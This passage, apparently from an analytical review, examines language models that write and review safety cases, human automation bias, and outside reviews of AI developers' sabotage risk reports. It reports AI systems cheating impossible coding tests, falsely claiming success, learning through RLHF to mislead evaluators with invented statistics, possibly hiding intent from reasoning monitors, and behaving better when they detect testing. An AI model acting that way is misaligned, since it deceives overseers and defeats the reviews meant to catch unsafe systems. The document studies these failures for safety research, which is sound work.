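Two of the researchers also rated 40 of the generated cases and found them, on average, about "moderately reasonable". They recommended using language models to write first drafts and having experts correct them.

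In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang applied the method to the part of an open-source self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go. No safety case was available, so they wrote one with 38 elements. GPT-4o's version had an average similarity to theirs of 0.82 with the full prompt and 0.21 with a bare one. The full prompt included material they had produced while writing their own case, so they had already done most of the thinking for GPT-4o.

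The human-written reference also has weaknesses. The analysis behind it requires predicted positions to be accurate to within one millimetre on average, which is unachievable for a pedestrian who may change direction. It also assumes that obstacles move independently, although when one driver brakes, the driver behind usually does too. The researchers acknowledge that Apollo's developers had not reviewed the case.

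GPT-4o would score higher on this measure by copying the millimetre than by correcting it. The paper's question is whether a language model can outperform human experts, but a score for similarity to the experts' text can't show that, because the best possible result is a tie.

### An agent that looks for evidence first

In August 2026, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues tested an agent on a real product, a wildfire monitor with sensors and a camera (*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*). The manufacturer has to show that the monitor meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The agent wrote 70 assurance cases covering seven of those requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86%) cited a source in the manufacturer's files.

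This is a real improvement on the X-ray machine's imaginary certificates, because the argument now depends on what the files contain and the prompt told the agent to be explicit about gaps. The researchers treat the 49 items without a citation as a sign of missing documentation, which a manufacturer would want to know about before an audit.

However, the count shows only that a citation is present. Ikhwantri and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether the evidence is correct. A citation of test 27 on the Cambrian line would have counted in full, although that test didn't check what it was supposed to.

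The researchers also trained a program to judge whether one statement supports another. It was right on about 21 of 24 pairs (88%) drawn from an independent auditor's records. The program only compares text with text, so a false test report could pass if it were clearly written. The paper's abstract gives an expert's plausibility score of 3.06 out of 5, which applies to this program's explanations, not to the 70 cases. The expert was the product's owner and a co-author of the paper.

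The study had no human-written case for comparison, so it can't show whether the agent did better or worse than an engineer would have. The Act also lets this manufacturer assess its own product, so there may be no outside reader to open the cited files.

| Study | Model | Human-written reference | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | GPT-4 | Two published cases, 9 and 14 elements | Similarity 0.87 and 0.89; "moderately correct" |
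| Odu and colleagues, patterns | GPT-4o | Four published partial cases, 24–27 elements | Similarity 0.71–0.92 with pattern, example and system information |
| Odu and colleagues, Baidu Apollo | GPT-4o | Researchers' own case, 38 elements | Similarity 0.82 with full prompt, 0.21 with bare prompt |
| Ikhwantri and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | None | 86% of evidence items cite a source |

The results in the first three rows describe models that are now two or three years old, and no comparable test of the leading models of 2026 has turned up. Even the agent study used a fairly small model that could run on local computers, because the company's documents were confidential. Current models would almost certainly make fewer mistakes with notation and follow patterns more closely. But a measure that gives higher scores for copying would be flawed whichever model was tested, and none of the four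 studies tested what matters most for the trust ratio, which is whether a generator given the files of an unsafe system would still produce a convincing argument.

### Right pieces, wrong links?

In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) looked at structure as well as wording. They reused generated cases from the work on GPT-4 and on patterns, and treated each case as a graph whose nodes include claims and evidence.

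| Source of the cases | Human-written cases | Node recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 2 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Odu and colleagues | 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Node recall is the share of elements in the human-written case that have a counterpart in the generated one. Edge F1 measures how closely the two cases agree on the links between elements. It combines the share of generated links that match a human-written link with the share of human-written links that the generated case reproduces. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

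Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the generated cases capture content more reliably than structure. If they are right, this is a serious weakness. Swapping the battery test with the bubble test in the drug pump's argument, which has twelve nodes and eleven links, leaves node recall at 1 and nine of the eleven links correct, for an edge F1 of 0.82. But two of the pump's three hazards then rest on irrelevant evidence.

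The study's numbers only weakly support the conclusion. Its program pairs human-written and generated elements to maximize their total similarity, and the paper states no minimum similarity for a pair. Without a minimum, a pump's safety case and an unrelated document with the same number of elements would have a node recall of 1.

Counting elements alone gives almost the same match rates as the study reports. In the first set, the generated cases average 16 elements and the human-written ones 11.5, so nearly every human-written element can be paired with a generated one. In the second set, the generated cases average 17 and the human-written ones 24, so about 71% can be paired, close to the reported 75%. The average similarity was only 0.04 in the first set and 0.11 in the second.

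The similarity score of 0.04 seems to be for the same 32 cases that scored between 0.87 and 0.89 in the original study. The two teams measured similarity differently, and neither reports what two unrelated safety cases would score, so it is hard to say whether either result is high or low.

The link scores may also reflect errors that were not in the generated arguments, because the original data contained the text of each generated element but no links, and Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o infer them afterwards. One comparison set contains only two human-written cases and the other five, and nobody measured how well two engineers would agree. One engineer might organise a pump's argument by hazard and the other by component, and their arguments would share few links even if both were good.

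The study also included programs trained to tell human-written cases from generated ones. Its abstract gives an F1 of about 0.94, while the detailed results for the main programs range from 0.96 to 0.98. These scores are not decisive, because the test set had 61 generated cases and only 11 human-written ones, so a program that always answered "generated" would score about 0.92.

The best programs classified about 70 of the 72 correctly, but they may have done so without learning how people argue. Of the 46 human-written cases in the full dataset, 39 are safety arguments for drones in a format that none of the generated cases share, so a program could do well just by recognising those. The researchers add that a program might also detect traces of the prompt that produced the links.

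One proposal is to use a program to flag machine-written arguments for closer inspection. This could help if a manufacturer hides how it produced a safety case, but a correct label wouldn't show whether the argument is sound.

### Claims without verbs

Bloomfield's trial tested whether Gemini Pro preserved the meaning of real claims when translating them into logic, which is a more specific measure than similarity. The model lost or altered the meaning of 13% of the claims. At that rate, an argument with as many claims as the one for the Swift aircraft would contain about 28 such errors. When the model translated the claims that kept their meaning back into English, 101 matched the original directly and 148 had minor differences.

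Some of the losses are easy to miss. "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", which removes most of what a reviewer would need to check. Other problems began with the human writers. The claim about a threat assessment originally read "Threat assessment by system architecture", which isn't an assertion because it has no verb, so the model had to add a verb.

Bloomfield recommends checking for incomplete sentences first, and suggests that claims that are hard to formalise may need attention anyway. That seems a better use of the tool than unattended translation, because a writer who has to supply a missing verb also has to decide what the evidence supports.

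### The NASA survey and what has changed since

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (May 2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman looked for scientific evidence to support the enthusiasm for these uses. They found 14 works, seven about generating arguments or parts of arguments and the rest about related uses, such as finding defeaters. Only eight of the 14 tried to measure how well the method worked, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that its method worked.

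Graydon and Lehman give little weight to quizzes about notation, because the answers are in manuals online. In the more important tests, a model had to reproduce something people had written. Graydon and Lehman object that the human-written examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating its training data. The examples were also small academic ones, and nobody had shown that they were worth reproducing.

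Memorised training data probably doesn't explain much of the results in the work on patterns, though the worry is reasonable. If GPT-4o had memorised the published cases, it should have scored higher than 0.23 with a plain prompt. The facts in the longer prompts are a simpler explanation for the high scores. The wildfire study largely avoids the problem because its documents were private.

That study also partly addresses the complaint about toy examples, since it used a real product and a company's untidy files. But its cases have only about five pieces of evidence each. Odu and colleagues cite an estimate that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 documents. None of the comparisons here used a case close to that size, so it remains unknown whether a language model can keep an argument that large consistent.

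Graydon and Lehman also describe language models as producing text without regard for truth, and expect them to struggle with unusual cases. Both points fitted the models of 2023 better than current ones, which can sustain long chains of correct reasoning, especially when a checker gives them feedback. Most premises in a safety case have no such checker, so greater ability helps less with a safety case than with a proof.

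Two of their objections don't depend on the model. The first is that similarity to a human text doesn't measure quality, and the graph study has since used similarity in place of quality in a more elaborate form. The second is that a language model may do better than an engineer who starts from a blank page and still do no better than one who has a good set of patterns or a checklist of common defeaters. None of the comparisons included an engineer with those aids.

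Graydon and Lehman are also sceptical about savings. They argue that thinking is the hard part of a safety case, so automating the typing may save little. The wildfire agent also finds the right page among scattered documents, which takes people considerable time. But the study gives no figure for hours saved, and someone still has to read the page the agent finds.

### What engineers learn by writing

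Even a perfect comparison of documents would miss the understanding that people may gain by writing a safety case by hand. Bloomfield distinguishes automation's effect on efficiency from its effect on understanding. Some of the effort of writing a safety case is wasted, such as struggling with complex documents, but people may also produce good safety cases because the struggle forces them to understand the system. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly treats a safety case partly as a way for a company to show that it understands its plant.

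For example, an engineer who has to argue that a nurse will hear the pump's battery alarm may realise that nobody has measured the noise on a ward, go and listen, and then design a louder alarm. A language model with the same files might notice the gap too, and the result could be just as good if the engineer acted on it. But the model might instead write a fluent sentence about the alarm's volume in decibels, and then nobody would visit the ward. The two documents could look equally complete, and a similarity score would not reflect the change to the pump.

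Writing by hand doesn't guarantee understanding, of course, and any insight that outside consultants gain from it leaves with them.

Language models could also help engineers think. Bloomfield had ChatGPT and Gemini suggest doubts about a real project and found that the dialogue supported understanding, but he warned that it can displace thinking and is "somewhat addictive". These are one expert's impressions from preliminary experiments. The claim that writing builds understanding has not been properly tested, and neither has the similar conjecture by Habli and colleagues.

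Such a test would be fairly cheap to run. One group of engineers could write the pump's safety case by hand while another corrected a generated draft. Researchers would then take the documents away and ask both groups what would happen if the hospital hung the drug bags higher or bought tubes from another supplier. If the second group did as well as the first and finished sooner, the argument for generated drafts would be much stronger. If it did worse, the manufacturer would have saved time on the document but would know less about its pump.

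## Whether reviewers catch the errors in machine-written arguments

A manufacturer that lets a language model write its safety case relies more on the reviewers, especially if the model always finishes the document. Researchers have tested parts of the review process, with both people and language models as reviewers. Most of the experiments come from outside safety engineering, but they bear on the serious worry that errors in machine-written work are harder to find than errors people make.

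### Corrected errors and disguised ones

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raised this worry about AI agents that do safety research and then assess how safe the next model is. Much of that work has no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, weak model shows about a large one. Human researchers get such questions wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect a machine's mistakes to be harder to spot.

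Their main reason is that developers train language models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose a model's arguments contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer finds 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Training could then remove the 72 obvious errors the reviewer found, either by teaching the model to get those points right or by teaching it to make the same mistakes in a subtler form.

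| | Errors in the arguments | Errors the reviewer finds | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 74 | 26 |
| Training corrects 72 obvious errors | 28 | 9 | 19 |
| Training disguises 72 obvious errors | 100 | 16 | 84 |

If training corrects the errors, the reviewer catches a much smaller share of those that remain, but fewer get through than before. So an argument doesn't necessarily deserve less trust just because its errors are harder to find. If training disguises the errors, three times as many get through. The reviewer can't easily tell which has happened, because finding 9 errors and finding 16 both look like a great improvement on 74.

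Some machine mistakes may also be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer may not think to check the file names, though the error is easy to fix once noticed.

Volume makes errors even harder to catch, because agents can write far more than people can read carefully. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate language models' answers, the evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and they reported an overwhelming mental load. A generated safety case can easily be long, formal and full of citations.

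Bowkis and colleagues also warn that safety arguments for very capable systems may use concepts that no human can follow. This is the most speculative part of their case. A regulator could refuse to accept an argument that nobody understands, unless a trustworthy checker can verify it.

They concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. But two figures they cite from developers' own reports should worry anyone who wants to generate safety cases. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, but a model asked to argue that an unsafe pump is safe also faces an impossible task, and it can only be honest by leaving the argument unfinished.

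Review matters more for AI systems than for physics, where later experiments usually expose a bad idea. For decades physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and the mistake did little harm. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

### Judging the argument or its writer

A reviewer who can't judge an argument directly may be able to judge where it came from. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses the example of a string theory textbook. A physicist can follow its claims, while other people have to go by the professors' reputation and the peer review.

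Most judgements rest partly on what an argument says and partly on beliefs about its source. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent one, and the detail would no longer count in his favour. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about science, citing an experiment in which reviewers mistook about a third of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones.

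Carlsmith also points out that people who check a colleague's work can usually assume the colleague was trying to do it well. They may not be able to assume this about an AI system. A review method that works for hand-written safety cases may therefore be too weak for generated ones, even if the documents look the same.

One way to get that assurance is to test the generator. An argument about AI safety methods, known as "automation collapse", shows what such testing leaves undone. If an AI system invents a safety method and people check it only by experiment, people must still explain why passing those experiments means that the method is safe. That explanation needs as much scrutiny as it would if they had invented the method themselves, so the automated approach collapses into the human one. To avoid this, people must check the AI's own reasoning, which they may do badly.

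The same applies to a generator of safety cases. If its maker tried it on 200 old pumps and it stopped before completing the argument for each faulty one, that would be impressive, but the regulator would still need a reason to think the next pump's faults will resemble the old ones. The generator could still be useful, because engineers could write one careful argument about it and reuse that argument for many pumps. They would have to revise it whenever the generator changed.

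### What a benchmark can settle

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a more optimistic reply in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026 through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They accept that automated researchers could be dangerous on work that people are bad at judging, but say that in their own study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

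In one study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents never saw the test questions, a separate program did the scoring, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Experienced human researchers had proposed fixes for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ones on all seven. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the people could not revise their ideas.

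Software that read the agents' working found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, an agent reran the same method, hoping chance would raise its score, much as the pump manufacturer made four attempts at a convincing argument. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

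The reply is a good one for this kind of question. In the pump's safety case, reviewers can use scales to check whether the pump delivers the right amount of drug, whoever wrote the claim. But no instrument can show whether the hazard list is complete. Similarly, a benchmark can measure how often a model deceives people in a set of test scenarios, but the safety case also has to claim that the scenarios are enough like real use. Chen and colleagues agree that their benchmarks are only proxies for behaviour after deployment and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

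Even when a benchmark is objective, a reader also has to check whether the wording matches the scores. Chen and colleagues say their methods largely preserve the models' general abilities. But on a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods, and five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 points. Every method passed the check because, with only 200 questions, it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. If the changes were pure noise, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand, or more often since some runs started from the same model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged, so "preserve" is a little strong.

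### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence on whether training corrects errors or disguises them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the model is then trained to produce answers that the program rates highly.

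The researchers hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with an argument supporting each answer, and ten students to judge computer programs. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

The training for questions used either ratings of similar arguments or general ratings of chatbot answers. For programs, the researchers imitated a hurried human by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. After training, people approved more answers in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

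| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Highest possible trust ratio before | Highest possible trust ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The real trust ratios were lower than those given, which assume that the evaluators accepted every correct answer, because the evaluators did not accept them all. After training on ratings of similar arguments, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

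The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests. But the wrong programs now often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read. On the questions, the model had become better at inventing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, although the model had made up the statistics. The real passage was available, but at about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) it was too long to read properly in three minutes.

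Training seems to have taught the model to hide its errors much more than to correct them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. So the problem came from training on the approval of people who had too little time to check the answers. Training a safety-case generator to satisfy busy assessors would reward hiding errors in the same way. It would be better to train it on whether its claims survived a long investigation.

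The models in this experiment were very small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and today's leading models would answer most of the questions correctly. An assessor also has weeks rather than minutes, but has far more to read. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to a real review, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being small.

### Trust without feedback

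Perhaps reviewers will trust machine-written arguments less and so hardly change their minds on reading one, as a reviewer who understood the trust ratio would. Generating many such arguments would then waste effort but not create false confidence.

Experiments published in November 2026 give some reason to doubt that people catch these errors unprompted. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues asked people 30 tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. The participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much people had learned to trust it.

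When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model's advice 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Trust usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment with feedback, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

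The participants in the first experiment were psychology students who had little at stake when they chose their answers and weren't allowed to look anything up, whereas a professional assessor can ask for the test report. But like the group that got no feedback, assessors seldom learn whether they were right. An unsafe pump may work for years before it harms anyone, and a pump they wrongly reject is never used, so nobody finds out that it was safe.

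### Experts and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make people follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer of a generated safety case could therefore accept a false claim about one hazard and overlook another that the document leaves out.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from machine errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

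| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, but still missed more than half. The AI system was imaginary, and the researchers had first made it look reliable, so the rates in a real hospital may differ. Other medical evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

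Some studies find no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the other nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An assessor who has to sign a safety case is an accountable expert doing a real task, so there is reason to hope for better results than from students answering a quiz, although the mammogram results suggest not expecting too much.

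*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone, but otherwise they can increase it. An assurance argument is a long explanation, so it should help a reviewer who only has to compare a claim with a test report. But checking that a hazard list is complete is nearly as much work as making a new one, so reviewers are most likely to defer on completeness, the claim that can do the most damage if it is wrong.

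*Trusting the Tool* also describes a simple remedy in which people decide before they see the machine's answer. For a pump, the assessor would list the hazards they expect before opening the safety case. If air in the vein is on the list but missing from the safety case, the gap is obvious. This takes time, but much less than writing a rival safety case.

### Language models that look for defeaters

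If people struggle with the volume, another language model could do some of the reviewing. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could find defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, in two assurance cases. One covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters that people had already found. The other was a fragment about a small drone's battery, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters. The model saw one claim at a time and received no other information about the system.

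It fully matched more than half of the known defeaters in each case and partly matched over a third. It missed 17 in all, fewer than 15%. It also suggested five plausible problems with the drone that the researchers had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging bird attacks, which apparently happen quite often.

The misses are more worrying than one would expect from their number, because the model did poorly on defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. A human analyst asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, because a similar signal from elsewhere could make the system look ready when it wasn't. The model treated the signal as the right one, much as the pump's engineers assumed that the drug flows only when the motor turns.

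GPT-3.5 is very old, and current models would surely miss less. But the design would still limit them, because it doesn't show the model the evidence. The model would produce the same doubts about a drone with a carefully tested battery monitor as about one with no testing. A list of these doubts can guide a reviewer, but its length doesn't indicate how safe the drone is.

The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, although some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, including problems caused by budget constraints. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters from a language model and judged only about 5% to be beyond repair because they were irrelevant or incoherent. About 52% were concrete about what was wrong, where and why. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while working on assurance cases and added about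 32% of its suggestions to them.

Viger argues that invented defeaters are a fairly safe kind of error because they create false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each one alone, but if two out of three suggestions don't end up in the case, a reviewer with 300 of them must read and set aside 200, and may start to skim. Bloomfield, who tried a similar search with two newer models, lists "swamping" among its drawbacks. A short list can also create false confidence if people take it as a sign that little is wrong.

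### Scoring whole assurance cases

In *LLMs as Judges* (November 2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for complete reviews of four human-written cases, including one for an infusion pump. Each model wrote a separate review of each case for each of four criteria: whether the argument was clear, followed the rules of GSN, said enough, and stood up to criticism. With three kinds of prompt and five repetitions, this made 960 reviews.

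The models scored the cases from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect), and their average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.75. These averages are hard to interpret because the set contained no case with deliberately added flaws for comparison. A judge that gave every case a 3 would have produced similar averages. The models also disagreed with each other, scoring between −0.16 and 0.15 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

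One of the researchers then rated the reviews on a similar scale, with 1 again the best. Given detailed instructions and an example, DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, wrote reviews that were very well explained, averaging between 1.1 and 1.3 for informativeness, but only moderately helpful, averaging between 1.9 and 3.0 for usefulness.

In the infusion pump case, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no evidence beneath it, about the most important flaw a reviewer could find in that document. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but wrongly reported that the claim about underinfusion also had no evidence. The two claims carried the same label, G3, which seems to have caused the error. All four models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, and they also raised objections about supporting documents they hadn't been given.

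Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't calculate how many the models missed or how often they raised a false alarm. Their conclusion that people still need to refine the reviews is fair for models from early 2025, but it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which no similar study seems to have tested.

A benchmark of AI systems that review scientific papers comes closer to the right test, because its designers planted the errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into papers, and the review systems struggled to find them, even though many were clumsy. Human raters thought 34% of a sample of 50 disrupted the flow of the text. A contradiction between two sentences should be one of the easier flaws to detect, since both sentences are on the page. The flaws in the earlier examples should be harder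 to detect, because the Cambrian requirement and test 27 were in separate documents and the pump's gravity problem wasn't in any document.

### What a second model adds

A second reviewer helps only if it notices flaws that the first one misses. None of these studies measured how often two models miss the same flaw in an assurance case. The low agreement between models in Yu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that they miss different flaws, because it concerns overall scores, and two models can score a case differently while overlooking the same flaw. All four of their models missed some unsupported claims and some repeated labels. Bowkis and colleagues also note that models can recognise an author from subtle clues, so a model might be too lenient when it reviews its own text or that of a closely related model. For an important review, it would be sensible to use a model from a different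 developer than the model that wrote the argument, though this may not help much if both learned from the same books and websites.

Bloomfield tried to estimate how many defeaters two models had both missed, using the overlap between the defeaters each had found. The method comes from counting fish. Biologists catch some, tag them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share have tags.

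Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a safety case, another finds 18, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the flaws, then 18 is 60% of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30

Together they found 26 different flaws, so about four remain. That would be very useful to know, because an ordinary review gives no idea of what it missed. The estimate depends on several assumptions, however, and language models strain all of them:

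| What goes wrong | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 × 18 ÷ 12 | 30 |
| Ten more flaws exist that neither model can see | 20 × 18 ÷ 12 | 30, when the truth is 40 |
| Each model also invents five flaws, all different | 25 × 23 ÷ 12 | 48, when the truth is 30 |
| A stricter judge counts only nine matches | 20 × 18 ÷ 9 | 40 |

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and they can't be detected from the two lists. False alarms raise it. The count of matches depends on judgement, as Bloomfield found when comparing defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini had suggested for a real project. ChatGPT's defeater was that a simplified model of a system could hide real defects. Gemini's was a more specific version, which named the simplified model and the timing and hardware failures it left out. These could count as one defeater or two.

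Bloomfield used about 40 defeaters to estimate a total of about 70, and the 20 most important to estimate a total of about 30. He called the numbers "not meaningful" and only a hint of what the method might do, partly because the models share training data. The models also missed the defeater he considered most important, though they found its general category, and the formula can't correct for this kind of miss.

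The method might work better with a person and a model, because they probably share fewer blind spots. In Viger's study with practitioners, only the people found about 23% of the defeaters, and only the model found about 30%. If both found the remaining 47%, the formula gives an estimate of about 15 more that neither found for every 100 on the combined list. That estimate is rough and probably too low, since the practitioners and the model were reading the same documents. Still, the figures are a good reason to use both, because either alone would have missed about a quarter of the combined list.

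### An experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have given reviewers hand-written and generated safety arguments for the same system, with known flaws in both. Wen and colleagues used answers they knew to be wrong, but a machine had written all of them. Jones and colleagues compared human advisers with language models, but on quiz questions. *Beyond Imitation* planted errors, but tested only software reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The experiment would be valuable, but as proposed it doesn't include human-written papers for comparison.

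A direct test would also need to give some reviewers versions without the planted flaws, to measure false alarms. If reviewers caught seven of ten flaws in the hand-written case but only four of the same ten in the generated one, that would be strong evidence that generated text makes people less careful.

A study that plants errors in the arguments wouldn't settle whether training removes the errors people catch and leaves the ones they miss, because the researchers would have chosen the errors. To test that, they would have to let the engineers and the model make their own mistakes, and pay experts to spend months looking for them after the ordinary review. They could then compare how many serious flaws got past the ordinary reviewers in each set of arguments. Even if a language model's errors were much harder to catch than an engineer's, fewer could get through if the model made few enough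 of them.

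## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' risk reports

AI developers publish long arguments about how dangerous their own models are, and a few outsiders have reviewed some of them claim by claim. These reports are the closest thing in AI to hand-written safety cases, so their faults give a rough idea of the standard that machine-generated ones would have to beat.

Anthropic calls its documents risk reports rather than safety cases because, it explains, a safety case might imply that the risk is below some level fixed in advance, whereas the reports only set out what the company believes the current level to be. The first was the *2025 pilot risk report*. Staff finished the main draft in August 2025, sent it to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and edited it after both had commented. In its account of the process, METR mentions drafts,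 interviews and written answers, but no language model composing the text. It is therefore reasonable to treat the pilot as hand-written, although the omission doesn't prove that it was.

### A wrong answer on a checklist

The pilot report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It covered nine ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It based its conclusion on three general claims: Opus 4 is unreliable at long and complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

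METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the report's overall conclusion. Its most valuable part was probably a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm in writing. One concerned the reasoning that Opus 4 writes out before it answers, which people and software can read for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. A devious model's reasoning would then look innocent about as often as a well-behaved model's.

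Anthropic first answered that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The writers seem to have believed a premise that nobody had checked closely enough, and nothing suggests bad faith. A language model drafting from their notes would have started from the same premise.

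An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. Some of the later issues were new, so the counts understate how many Anthropic resolved. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Opus 4 might follow bad motives "instinctually", without writing any reasoning about them. METR was also unimpressed by trials in which auditors had found flaws that researchers had planted in a model, because those flaws were broad, common and surprising, and the auditors might still miss a rare and subtle one.

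METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to test whether their accounts matched, but had completed only one interview by the time it finished its review. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into training.

### Quiet weeks as evidence

Anthropic wrote a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and METR reviewed it in March. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better as a result. METR also noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

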